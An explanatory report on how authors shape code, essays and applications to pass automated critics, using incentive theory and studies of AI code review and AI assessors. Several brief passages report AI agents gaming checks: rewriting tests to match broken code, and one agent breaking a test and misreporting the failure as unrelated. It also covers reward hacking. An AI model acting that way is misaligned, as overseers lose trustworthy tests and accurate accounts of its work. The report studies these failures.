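# When people shape their work to pass an AI critic instead of doing the task well

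## What automated critics do and where people meet them

An automated critic is software that judges or comments on a piece of work. Programmers encounter linters and AI code reviewers, students encounter plagiarism checkers, AI-text detectors and essay scorers, and some scientists now receive machine-written reviews of their papers. In this report, the author is the person whose work the critic checks, and a human reviewer is a person who judges the same work after or alongside the critic. Automated review is already routine in software. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), from the web-infrastructure company Cloudflare, reports that the company ran its AI code reviewer 131,246 times in thirty days. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites figures from the code-hosting site GitHub showing that more than one in five reviews there involves an AI agent (a program that carries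 out multi-step tasks on its own).

An author whose work is reviewed by a critic aims both to do the task well and to pass the review, and the same edits usually serve both aims.

Suppose a company is halfway through moving its user accounts from an old database to a new one. A programmer adds a page where customers can read their invoices, and the new code checks logins against the old database. The programmer submits the change as a pull request, a proposed edit that colleagues can inspect before it joins the main code. Within minutes an AI reviewer comments that the code ignores a possible error, a variable has a vague name, and the new function lacks a test. The programmer fixes all three, and after one more round of edits to the test, the AI reviewer has no further comments. A colleague with six more requests waiting sees a tidy change and a clean review, skims the code and approves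 it. Two weeks later a customer closes an account. Only the new database records the closure, so anyone who still has the password can go on reading the invoices.

The programmer's edits all improved the code but left the fault in place. The story is invented, but freeCodeCamp describes a real change with the same flaw. An AI agent had connected three new endpoints (addresses where a program answers requests) to login code that the company had spent a quarter trying to retire. The tests passed because user records still existed in both databases. In that case, a human reviewer noticed the problem on the second read.

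### Kinds of critic

The simplest critic of code is the linter, which compares a program's text with a list of patterns. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI product whose code was written entirely by AI agents, and mentions linters that enforce naming conventions and limits on file size. A linter can check a name's form, but not whether the name describes what the function does. A static analyser traces how values could move through a program without running it, and warns of problems such as a file that some path never closes or customer input that reaches a database command unfiltered. But it has no access to the program's purpose. In the invoice case, both databases return valid logins, so a static analyser would report nothing unless somebody had written a rule against the old one.

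Critics of prose work from even less evidence. A text-matching plagiarism checker compares runs of words with a stored collection of web pages, articles and earlier student papers, and reports the overlap. It misses borrowed ideas that have been reworded and text copied from sources outside the collection. An AI-text detector estimates how likely it is that a language model produced a text, using statistical features such as how predictable each next word is. It analyzes only the finished text, not the drafts or the writer, and its estimate doesn't measure whether the text is true. An essay scorer predicts the mark that a human examiner would give, because its developers fitted it to essays that humans had marked. Older scorers rely on features such as length, vocabulary and sentence structure, so an essay may not lose marks for a factual error such as putting a war in the wrong century.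 Scorers built on language models can catch that kind of error, but they still can't observe what the student understood.

A language-model reviewer writes its comments in ordinary sentences, and their quality depends heavily on what its operators give it to read besides the work itself. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained its own code reviewer. Most earlier attempts had given the model little more than the changed lines. With access to the whole codebase and the ability to run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Cloudflare's system sends a large change to seven or more AI agents, but the company says it can still miss why engineers designed a system the way they did, whether other services that depend on a changed interface have been updated, and bugs that appear only under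 particular timing. Among the developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54% met incomplete AI comments at least half the time, and 32% traced incorrect comments to project knowledge that nobody had made explicit. Osmani says an AI reviewer will seldom notice that code fails to meet a requirement nobody wrote down, which is the kind of requirement the invoice page failed to meet.

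For any critic, therefore, defects are either checked, meaning they are of a kind it can detect, or unchecked, meaning they are not. Some engineers want this division to be explicit. In *What Is Code Review For?*, Glyph assigns logical errors to automated tests, common mistakes to linters and common security problems to scanners, and asks teams not to blame human reviewers for missing these. This implies that people should focus on the remaining kinds of defects, which they can do only if they know what those are.

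### Catch rates and false alarms

Two numbers describe how well a critic performs. Take an AI reviewer that goes through 200 functions, 20 of which contain a real defect (the counts are made up):

| | Functions with a defect | Functions without one |
|---|---|---|
| Critic comments | 12 | 6 |
| Critic stays silent | 8 | 174 |

The catch rate, also called recall, is the share of real defects that the critic finds, here 12 of 20, or 60%. The six comments on sound functions are false alarms, a third of all its comments. Functions the critic doesn't comment on are less likely to have a defect: about 4% of them do (8 of 182), compared with 10% of all functions. If the author repairs all twelve reported defects, the next review may well come back clean, even though 40% of the original defects remain. If those eight are of kinds the critic doesn't check for, further rounds with it will not remove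 them, and finding them depends on the human reviewer. The reviewer's conditional catch rate is the share of the critic's misses that they find, so a reviewer who finds two of the eight has a rate of 25%.

Developers of critics trade the two numbers against each other. Trębacz and colleagues accepted a somewhat lower catch rate for the sake of fewer false alarms, on the grounds that engineers bypass a noisy tool. They want findings that maximise

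$$pS - V - (1 - p)F$$

where *p* is the chance that the comment is correct, *S* the cost that a correct comment saves, *V* the cost of having a person check it, and *F* the damage from a false alarm. Say that a caught bug saves an hour, that checking a comment takes five minutes, and that a false alarm does ten minutes' worth of damage. A comment is then worth posting once its chance of being right exceeds about 21%. If a false alarm does an hour's damage, because engineers start to ignore the tool, the threshold rises to about 54%. Silence from a critic tuned this way can mean that it found nothing, or that it found something and the odds fell short. Cloudflare keeps its reviewer to about 1.2 findings per review on purpose. Its instructions to the security reviewer rule out comments on theoretical risks with unlikely preconditions and on flaws in code that the change does not affect.

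A published catch rate also depends heavily on which defects the testers chose. CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, caught 44% of bugs in one benchmark that Osmani cites. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of blog posts and Reddit threads, quotes a practitioner who says it caught about 82% of planted bugs. On real work nobody has the full list of defects, so the true catch rate is unknown. Trębacz and colleagues could measure recall only against problems that people had already confirmed. In a talk with the same title as that study, Trębacz (2025) adds that even very experienced engineers find it hard to judge whether a comment is correct when the code is not their own. Osmani also reports one engineer's trial in which four AI reviewers read the same 146 pull requests and flagged 617 distinct places. Only one reviewer flagged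 the place in 93.4% of cases, and all four never flagged the same place. Some of those comments were surely false alarms, so the figure overstates how much each tool misses, but a clean report from any one of them is still weak evidence that the code has no defects.

### Gates and advice

A gate is a critic whose approval the author needs before the work is accepted, while other critics only advise. GitHub's Copilot reviewer is advisory by default. It leaves comments, which do not count towards the approvals a change needs. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a setting that lets an administrator make Copilot's approval count for selected parts of the codebase.

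Developers can easily ignore an AI reviewer that only gives advice. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that in GitHub projects that had installed AI reviewers, developers changed the code after 0.9% to 19.2% of valid AI comments, depending on the tool, compared with 60% of valid human comments. This is one argument for gates, which block a change until its author has dealt with the AI reviewers' findings. The maintainers of Bernstein, a software project, now use one because real defects shipped when the findings were only advisory, according to the project's *Review-bot acknowledgement protocol*.

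Cloudflare runs a critic that falls in between. It approves an otherwise clean change with one warning but blocks any change with a critical finding. A human reviewer can override the block by commenting "break glass", which happened 288 times in the first month, on 0.6% of changes. Changes went through 2.7 reviews on average, so the revise-and-resubmit loop in the invoice story is ordinary practice, but the average alone doesn't show whether the later rounds improved the software. A developer can also reply "won't fix", and the system then treats the finding as resolved without any change to the code. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) likewise had to count a comment as resolved when a collaborator marked it so, which is weaker evidence than a repair.

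The repository for Lopopolo's project at OpenAI has few formal gates, but the agents working on it are instructed to keep revising their code "until all agent reviewers are satisfied". Human review is optional.

### Goodhart's law and three behaviours

In *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975), the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about audits of British universities in *'Improving Ratings'* (1997), gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The measure is a proxy, which people use because what they care about is harder to observe. For example, a queue outside a restaurant is a fair proxy for good food, but it stops being one if the owner pays people to stand in it.

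A lack of objections from a critic is a proxy for sound work, and so is a passing test. Osmani warns of coding agents that break a program's behaviour and then rewrite the test to match, so that the test passes but no longer shows whether the program works correctly. Human authors usually shift their effort toward satisfying the proxy less blatantly. Economists have modelled why people put more effort into the parts of a job that are measured.

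Goodhart's law describes only one way the faulty invoice page could have come about. The programmer may have been aiming at the critic, spending the afternoon on whatever would clear its comments and none of it on deciding which database to use. Or the programmer may not have been trying to please the critic, but simply made less effort because they assumed the AI reviewer would find any mistakes. It is also possible that the programmer worked as carefully as ever and made an honest mistake, and that the colleague was at fault for taking a clean review as proof that the code was right. The colleague's error would be over-reliance, which means accepting a critic's judgement when it is wrong, including when it fails to flag a real defect. Trębacz and colleagues name over-reliance as a serious risk of their own tool.

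These behaviours all harm the customer in the same way, so researchers cannot tell them apart by counting only the defects that reach users, but they can with other measurements. If authors aim at the critic, they should spend about as much time on the work as before, and the defects it checks for should become rarer while other defects stay as common or increase. If authors make less effort, their first drafts should get worse in every respect, including those the critic checks. Over-reliance does not change the author's draft, but it lowers the reviewers' conditional catch rate compared with what the same reviewers achieve on the same work without the critic.

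Practitioners in the sources that Agarwal and colleagues analysed describe reviewers who skim because AI agents produce more code than anyone can read. From outside, this resembles over-reliance on a critic, but it could happen without one. Activity logs do not settle which is happening. In the same researchers' GitHub data, agents' pull requests got more or less independent review than human ones, depending on whether the developer who launched the agent was counted as a reviewer or as the author.

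An author who does what the critic asks isn't necessarily doing any of these things either, since following a critic is often simply good work. *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) reports an experiment by the company Imbue in which one AI agent wrote code, another reviewed it and a third acted on the review. In one task the original code passed 22 of 23 tests, the reviewer found two problems, and all four versions of the fixing agent then passed all 23. Imbue also ran the reviewer on 15 changes that were already correct. It raised issues with eight, mostly asking for more tests, and only one change got worse after an agent responded. The title refers to cases like one in which a weaker model added the requested tests but also rewrote some rounding arithmetic that nobody had asked about, broke an existing test and logged the failure as unrelated. People may well respond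 differently from agents, but these results make it hard to treat compliance as a symptom without checking whether the task came out better.

### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight methods use AI to help people supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge well alone. Trębacz presents OpenAI's code reviewer as an example, since people's ability to check code has to keep up with the amount that AI writes. The use of AI to review AI-written code is spreading. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by CodeRabbit, in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote. Author and critic can then be the same model, as they are at OpenAI, where Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to game its own checks. They concede that no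 clean measurement of this exists. Instead, they compare how often a review comment leads to a code change, which is 46% of the time on AI-written pull requests and 53% on human-written ones, and they conclude that oversight has not meaningfully weakened. An AI critic may also assist or check raters, who are people paid to judge AI outputs, often to produce training data for the next model. If raters learn which verdicts the critic will accept, or stop looking wherever it flags no problems, the next model learns from their errors. Experiments with human-AI teams have begun to measure how well people judge with such help.

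## Why effort moves to what the critic can see

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out what is now the standard economic explanation of why measured work displaces unmeasured work. It begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Some reformers favored this because they expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected teachers to drill basic skills and give up whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and skill in writing and speaking. Their objection was about where teachers would direct their effort, not how much effort they would make.

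### One worker, two kinds of effort

Suppose a worker puts effort *m* into a task the employer can measure and effort *u* into one the employer cannot. The worker earns a fixed wage plus a bonus *b* for each unit of measured output, and bears a burden *C*(*m*, *u*) in time and fatigue. The employer benefits from both kinds of effort.

The worker adds measured effort until the cost of one more unit equals *b*. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people take some pleasure in working, up to a limit, so the worker also puts in some unmeasured effort, even though nobody pays for it. The worker adds unmeasured effort until its marginal cost reaches zero, when the next unit would start to feel like a burden.

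Now the employer raises the bonus, and measured effort goes up. What happens to the other kind depends on how the two interact in the worker's costs. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) gives the definitions compactly: two tasks are substitutes if effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and complements if it lowers it. In symbols, each extra unit of *m* changes *u* by

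$$\frac{du}{dm} = -\frac{C_{mu}}{C_{uu}}$$

where *C*<sub>mu</sub> is the amount that a unit of measured effort adds to the marginal cost of unmeasured effort, and *C*<sub>uu</sub>, which is always positive, is the rate at which unmeasured effort grows more tiring as the worker does more of it. If the tasks are substitutes, *C*<sub>mu</sub> is positive and a bigger bonus reduces unmeasured effort. If they are complements, the same bonus increases it. Both cases occur in programming. Renaming variables to satisfy a linter uses up time that could have gone into the design. Writing a missing test for a login function, on the other hand, means reading that function, and someone who has just read it will find it easier to notice that it queries the wrong database.

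Leaving aside the worker's dislike of uncertain pay, the best bonus for the employer is

$$b = B_m - B_u\,\frac{C_{mu}}{C_{uu}}$$

where *B*<sub>m</sub> and *B*<sub>u</sub> are the values to the employer of one more unit of each kind of effort. The employer should pay what the measured work is worth, minus the value of the unmeasured work that it displaces. With complements the second term changes sign, and the employer should pay more than the measured work is worth by itself. With strong substitutes the best bonus can even fall below zero.

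In the extreme case, which most resembles a working day, the worker cares only about total hours. Any bonus for the measured task, however small, then leads the worker to spend every hour on it. With no bonus, the worker will put in a comfortable number of hours and does not mind how they are divided, so the employer can ask for a sensible division. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home renovation contracts seldom reward finishing on time, although delays are common and homeowners hate them. A contractor with a bonus for speed would spend less time on courtesy and attention to detail, which no contract can measure. Commercial builders often do work under contracts that reward speed. The paper's explanation is that commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality.

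### Ten hours and twenty defects

The same reasoning applies to a programmer and a critic. In an invented example, a code change has ten defects that the critic checks for and ten that it doesn't. Each checked defect will do users 1 unit of harm, and each unchecked defect will do 3. Each defect takes an hour to remove, and the programmer has ten hours.

| What happens in the ten hours | Complaints left | Harm left |
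|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 40 |
| The author removes the checked defects | 0 | 30 |
| The author removes the unchecked defects | 10 | 10 |
| The critic repairs the checked defects and the author removes the others | 0 | 0 |

An author who works through the critic's complaints earns a perfect score but leaves three times as much harm as one who ignores them. If the critic makes the repairs itself, they no longer take hours from the author's other work, and the conflict between raising the score and reducing harm disappears.

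Most tools fall between those cases, since they shorten a repair without eliminating the work. If a checked defect takes *h* hours to fix, an author who fixes all ten has 10 − 10*h* hours for the rest and leaves 30*h* units of harm. Ignoring the critic leaves 10 units, so fixing the checked defects is better when *h* is less than a third of an hour, or twenty minutes. Below that threshold, fixing a checked defect also removes more harm per hour than working on an unchecked one, so the critic's list is the right place to start.

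In practice, unchecked defects take longer to find and fix than checked ones, because the critic shows the author where the defects it reports are, while the author has to search for the others. The example leaves out this search time, so it makes the author's job look easier than it is. Having to search makes it more tempting to neglect unchecked defects, and it also reduces the harm the author can remove in an hour spent trying to do the task well.

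Having the critic make repairs helps only if the author uses the saved time to fix defects it doesn't check. If the author stops once the critic has fixed the checked defects, the work gets a perfect score but 30 units of harm remain, the same result as if the author had spent ten hours on the critic's complaints.

### Gaming and improvement

Computer scientists study a related problem called strategic classification. A classifier is a rule that sorts cases, for example into accept and reject, using measurable facts about each case, called features. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game in which a player called Jury publishes a classifier and a player called Contestant, having seen it, may alter the features at some cost. Acceptance is worth +1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so a Contestant who would otherwise be rejected alters the features only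 if it can win acceptance at a cost below 2.

Their example is school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child will do at school, so a school could use it to select pupils. But books are fairly cheap, and parents who knew the rule could buy large numbers of books that nobody reads.

In this game, Jury tries to classify people as they were before they responded, so every response counts as a distortion. That suits the review spam from a Brazilian social network on which Hardt and colleagues tested their method, because a spammer who rewords a message has not become a better reviewer. It suits code review less well, because a programmer who closes a file after a comment that it was left open has improved the program.

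*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) defines improvement as a response that changes the true outcome for the better, and gaming as one that changes the prediction but not the outcome. If a static analyser gives a correct warning about a fault, repairing the fault is improvement. Adding a comment that suppresses the warning is gaming, because the warning disappears but the program behaves exactly as before.

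By this definition, the author who spent ten hours on checked defects was not gaming, because every edit was an improvement and the harm fell from 40 to 30. But the author could have reduced the harm further in the same hours, and inspecting each edit for bad faith would not reveal that loss. Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, allow for such cases by separating whether a change has a real effect from whether the evaluator wants it. For example, a patient can lower the risk of heart disease through diet or cholesterol-lowering drugs. Both work, but a doctor may prefer a scoring rule that encourages the diet.

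### Which effort a rule can induce

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) assume that some responses to evaluation are welcome, and ask when an evaluator can bring them about. They quote the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who lists seven ways teachers respond to high-stakes tests: working more effectively, teaching more, working harder, reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating. Supporters of testing hope for the first three, but the author with the perfect score responded with the fourth, reallocation.

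In their model, a person divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions. Each action raises one or more features, and the evaluator observes the features but not the actions. The evaluator picks a scoring rule under which raising a feature never lowers the score, and the person divides the effort to score as high as possible.

Their main example is a student who faces a test and some homework. An hour of study adds 2 to each score. An hour spent preparing to cheat adds 3 to the test score, and an hour of copying answers from the internet adds 3 to the homework score. Although cheating and copying are the quickest ways to raise the individual scores, grading can still make study worthwhile, because matching an hour of study on both takes 40 minutes of cheating plus 40 minutes of copying. If marks rise in proportion to effort and the teacher weights the two pieces of work equally, an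 hour of study earns 4 and an hour of either alternative earns 3. If the teacher counts only the test, study earns 2 and cheating 3. If cheating and copying each added 5 an hour, matching an hour of study would take only 48 minutes in all, and no choice of weights would get the student to study.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that an evaluator can induce a person to put all their effort into one action if and only if no mix of other effort taking less than an hour would leave every feature the evaluator sees at least as high as an hour of that action would. For a combination of actions, the same test applies to the whole set. They also prove that if any rule of this kind works, a simple weighted sum of the features works too, so a more elaborate formula won't help when the condition fails.

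Fixing a defect the critic doesn't check for improves nothing the critic reports, so an author can skip that work and keep the same score. If authors care only about the score, no weighting of the critic's findings will lead them to look for such defects.

The student's case offers a partial solution, because studying helped in two places at once. Working out how a login system should behave may likewise remove both the defects a critic checks for and those it doesn't. With a single critic, though, people would do this only if it were the fastest way to clear that critic's complaints, and editing the code directly is usually faster. If a test suite and a static analyser respond to different things, understanding the system can be the fastest way to satisfy both, even when it is not the fastest way to satisfy either one alone. A second critic that rewards the same superficial edits as the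 first would not help.

All this assumes that the evaluator knows how each kind of effort affects each feature. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) recounts a result that designing incentives for improvement is at least as hard as causal inference. A company may find that well-named code has fewer faults, but it would have to find out whether better names prevent faults or whether careful programmers both choose better names and make fewer mistakes.

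### What decides the outcome

The critic in the ten-hour example detects half of the defects but only a quarter of the harm. If each checked defect did 3 units of harm and each unchecked one did 1, instead of the reverse, the author who aimed at the critic and the author who aimed at the task would do the same work and each leave 10 units of harm. Aiming at the critic leaves more harm than aiming at the task to the extent that fixing checked defects removes less harm per hour than fixing unchecked ones. A catch rate that counts all defects equally gives little idea of this difference.

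An author has more to gain from satisfying a critic that acts as a gate than one that only advises. In the terms of Hardt and colleagues, advice that nobody enforces offers almost no reward for compliance, so only easy changes are worth making. A gate makes the whole value of the accepted work depend on the verdict. Efthymiou and colleagues work out that when passing is all that counts, a person makes the easiest set of changes that reaches the threshold and then stops. If each improvement to a feature takes as much effort as the last, people who already pass do nothing, and others put all their effort into the one feature that brings the most progress for it. If improving any one feature gets steadily harder, they spread their effort over several, still favouring those that bring the most progress.

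Under a pass threshold, an author can stop fixing visible defects once the work passes. Suppose the gate lets a change through with three minor complaints outstanding. The author needs seven hours to pass and can spend the other three on unchecked defects, which leaves 24 units of harm instead of 30. An author who cares only about passing stops after seven hours and leaves 33. A ranking has no such stopping point, because one more visible improvement may always gain a place. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) models this for machine-learning contests and uses code from Kaggle, a site that hosts them, to measure the kinds of effort involved. Contestants put too much effort into mechanical work that raises the visible score, which AI has made easier, and too little into the creative work that the organiser wants. Making visible work easier can therefore free time for the task under a gate, but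 in a contest it can draw more effort into visible work.

Retries help authors improve their work when each round exposes another real defect, but they can also get a faulty draft accepted if the critic's verdicts vary from one run to the next. If a critic passes a certain bad draft 20% of the time and each run is independent, an author who may submit it five times has a 67% chance of getting it accepted without correcting anything. Authors can also learn from repeated submissions which wording or layout the critic rewards. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of AI reviewing in science, points out that developers usually test AI reviewers on fixed collections of manuscripts, and that these tests become less informative once authors can query the reviewer and adapt to it.

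People can tailor their work to a critic only as far as they can predict its verdict, which suggests keeping the criteria vague. In 1830 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they could not know which part the examiners would test. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) applies the multitask model to this idea. In the paper, an employer wants balanced effort on two tasks but does not know which one the worker finds easier. If the employer publishes the pay formula, the worker puts more effort into the easier task. If the employer instead commits to choosing at random between two formulas, one favouring each task, a worker who dislikes risk will balance effort across the tasks as insurance against either choice.

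However, the employer has to compensate the worker for that risk, and a transparent formula works better if the worker is not cautious enough to hedge or if balance is not worth much to the employer. The model also assumes that the employer can measure both tasks. A defect that the critic doesn't check has no weight under any version of its criteria, so uncertainty about the weights gives people no reason to look for it. Efthymiou and colleagues also find that people who are unsure about a classifier favour the features they expect to matter most and are surest about, which may not be the ones the evaluator cares about. Hardt and colleagues and Kleinberg and Raghavan both note that outsiders can learn a secret rule by watching its decisions, and Kleinberg and Raghavan add that insiders have an advantage until that happens.

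Measuring results later can catch defects that the critic misses, because a fault that was invisible at review may be obvious once customers run into it. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) analyse a classifier backed by audits. One applicant in their model can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or misreport assets at a cost of 0.2. Being caught instead of accepted makes the applicant worse off by 2. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected cost of misreporting is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant fakes. At 40% it is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead. Faking loses its advantage when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught reaches the 0.4 saved by faking, which here happens at 20%. They also find that welfare is highest with just enough auditing to deter gaming, because audits sometimes accuse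 honest people.

Their audits check for faked features, so they would miss an author who only neglects unchecked defects. The same reasoning applies even if someone traces faults back to the author. Suppose an author gains 1 for each complaint cleared and, with probability *q*, is later held responsible for the full harm from any defect left in the code. An hour on a checked defect is then worth 1 + *q* and an hour on an unchecked one is worth 3*q*, so the author switches to unchecked defects when *q* exceeds one half.

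Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a similar conclusion about who should own a business asset. A fast-food franchisee keeps at least 90% of sales revenue, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically gets no bonus for sales or profit. They argue that a strong incentive to sell is safe for the franchisee, who also benefits from the restaurant's long-term value, but would lead the manager to neglect that value. A contractor who leaves once a code change passes review is more like the manager, because only a programmer who stays to maintain the code benefits from its long-term quality.

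These models hold the evaluator's behaviour fixed once the rules are in place, but *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) allows it to change. In its model, researchers choose between exploratory research and work designed for acceptance, and reviewers choose between careful assessment and quick proxies. Researchers who win acceptance with little effort submit more papers. The extra load gives reviewers more reason to rely on proxies, which rewards the same researchers again. If this feedback is strong enough, a field can settle into either of two stable states, depending on where it starts.

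### Authors who care about the work

An obvious objection is that programmers, writers and scientists do not work only for a score. Many would be ashamed to ship a change that let strangers read a customer's invoices. Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Bonus Culture*, build this into the multitask model by giving the worker a motivation *v* for each unit of unmeasured effort. It covers conscience and pride in good work, and also fear of stigma or of personal legal liability. The worker now adds unmeasured effort until its marginal cost equals *v*, where before it had to equal zero. With a simple quadratic cost function in which the tasks are substitutes of strength γ, between 0 and 1, unmeasured effort comes to

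$$u = \frac{v - \gamma b}{1 - \gamma^2}$$

as long as the worker does some of both tasks. With γ at one half, the result for two levels of motivation is:

| Reward for measured work (*b*) | Unmeasured effort if *v* = 1 | Unmeasured effort if *v* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.33 |

The objection is right about the level of effort. At the highest reward, the less motivated worker has abandoned the unmeasured task, while the other still puts a good deal of effort into it. But doubling the reward reduces each worker's unmeasured effort by the same 0.67 units. More motivated workers have more unmeasured effort to lose, but in this model they respond just as strongly to the reward. The equation also treats motivation as fixed, so the loss would be greater if rewards for pleasing a critic reduced it. If the tasks are complements, γ is negative, and a higher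 reward increases unmeasured effort for both workers. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the argument to AI systems. A system that gives some weight to true quality will still put too little effort into the aspects that its evaluation leaves out.

In the ten-hour example, concern for users has the same effect as the risk of answering for defects later. If the author values each unit of harm prevented at *v* and each cleared complaint at 1, the unchecked defects come first when *v* is above one half. With an advisory critic, a conscientious author can fix those defects first and accept the poor score. With a strict gate, the change can't ship while complaints are outstanding, and repairs help nobody until it ships. Even an author who cares only about users therefore has to spend the first ten hours on the checked defects. After that, the author's concern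 for users helps if the author is willing and able to work another ten hours.

Conscientious authors also have to decide where to look for defects. As in the example of the 200 functions, code the critic doesn't flag is less likely to contain a defect, so an author who wants to prevent as much harm as possible has good reason to spend less time on it if there is more useful work elsewhere. This is sensible when the critic can detect the kind of defect in question. In the invoice case it could not, and even a programmer who cared a great deal about customers could have been reassured when the critic flagged nothing.

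## How people behave when a machine judges them

The multitask model predicts how people divide their effort when a score determines their reward, but it does not distinguish between human and machine scoring. Some recent studies compare people who expect a machine to judge them with people who expect a human to. Others follow sports officials before and after a machine could overturn their calls.

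### Captions written for ChatGPT

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) asked 208 online workers in the United States to caption 20 photographs of daily life. They told 105 of the workers, chosen at random, that ChatGPT would grade their captions, and told the other 103 that a graduate student would. Neither group knew about the other. Both knew that a good caption should be interesting, effortful and accurate, and each caption had to be 150 to 400 characters long. Workers received $8, plus $1 for each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its image. The same share of captions won bonuses in both groups, so it made no difference whether workers thought ChatGPT graded leniently or harshly.

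ChatGPT and three graduate students later graded every caption, whichever grader its writer had expected. The top grade was 9.

| Average per caption | Writing for a human | Writing for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 229 | 251 |
| Time in seconds | 94 | 85 |
| Share containing pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Grade from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Grade from the students | 4.97 | 5.07 |

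The researchers treat pasting as the main sign that a worker used outside help, such as ChatGPT itself. Pasting also accounts for most of the difference in speed, since typed captions took nearly three times as long as pasted ones. If a typed caption takes 101 seconds and a pasted one 34, the two groups' pasting rates alone would give averages of 94 and 88 seconds. Workers who typed their captions spent about the same time on each one, whichever grader they expected.

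When the researchers asked directly, 13 of the 208 workers admitted using a tool like ChatGPT. The researchers then offered each worker a dollar for correctly predicting whether an AI-text detector would flag any of their captions, and 29 predicted that it would. Those 29 included half of the 26 workers who had pasted text into at least 18 of their 20 captions. Workers faced no penalty for being flagged, so these answers are weak evidence of how writers behave when detection is a threat.

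ChatGPT gave lower marks to workers who were writing captions for it than to people who had no idea it would read theirs. If the first group had gamed it successfully, they should have scored higher. They may have tried less hard for a machine, or they may have tried to please it and guessed wrongly about what would earn high marks.

There is some evidence for both explanations. Almog and colleagues asked people how happy a high score from their assigned grader made them, apart from the money. Those with a human grader averaged 4.41 out of 5, and those with ChatGPT 4.09, so a human's approval may have been an extra reason to do well. The workers may also have guessed wrong about what graders wanted. Almog and colleagues suspect that they expected human graders to prefer short, polished captions, and workers with human graders did write less. But an extra 100 characters raised the student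 graders' scores by about 1 point, compared with about half a point for ChatGPT's.

That preference for length helps explain why the students' raw grades favored the captions written for ChatGPT by 0.10 points. Those captions were 22 characters longer on average, a difference associated with about 0.22 points more from the students. The students also gave higher grades to captions with pasted text, which were twice as common in the ChatGPT group. When the researchers compared typed captions only with typed ones and pasted only with pasted, the students' grades no longer differed between the groups, but ChatGPT still gave higher grades to the captions written for humans. At equal length, both ChatGPT and the students gave lower grades to the captions written for ChatGPT. The gap was 12% to 21% of a standard deviation, depending on the measure of quality, and it remained statistically significant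 after the researchers accounted for each person having written many captions.

Comparing captions of equal length gives weaker evidence than random assignment would normally provide, because the choice of grader changed how much people wrote. A caption of 250 characters was typical in the ChatGPT group but longer than average in the other group, where it may have come from an unusually motivated worker. Comparing such captions could make the ChatGPT group look worse even if nobody's effort had changed. ChatGPT's raw grades avoid this problem, but they come from a single grader, the 2024 GPT-4o model.

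An employer might also see no harm in the result. The students, judging the captions as submitted, slightly preferred the ones written for ChatGPT. Grading everything with ChatGPT cost $11.67, while the students' grading cost $6,480.

### What people expect an AI to reward

The caption workers had to guess what ChatGPT would like. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) studied such guesses directly in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, which reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. Most of the studies concerned applications for jobs, college places or membership of a research pool. People who expected an AI to assess them described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human.

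In one study, 513 participants imagined applying to a college and said how they would approach an unspecified task. On a seven-point scale, those expecting an AI assessor rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). They also believed much more strongly that analytical qualities mattered in their assessment.

The researchers then tested whether this belief caused the change. Participants ranked eight traits, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them, and strong performers could win places in a real research pool. The ranks of the four analytical traits add up to between 10 and 26, with a lower total meaning that participants presented themselves as more analytical. The median was 18 for people expecting an algorithm and 20 for those expecting a person. A third group also expected an algorithm, but first had to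 write down why their ideas about its strengths might be wrong. Their median was 20, the same as with a human assessor. In a further study, participants wrote down why the algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, and their median rose to 21, compared with 20 for those expecting a human.

This is good evidence that people were tailoring their answers to the assessor, because their self-descriptions changed when the researchers changed participants' beliefs about what would earn a good assessment. The shifts are small, but they could matter near a cut-off. In another study, people who weren't being assessed rated their analytical approach at 5.42, compared with 5.60 for those assessed by a human and 5.85 for those assessed by an AI. Goergen and colleagues calculated that if an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, a threshold they chose as an illustration, 27%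 of participants would get through under AI assessment but not under human assessment.

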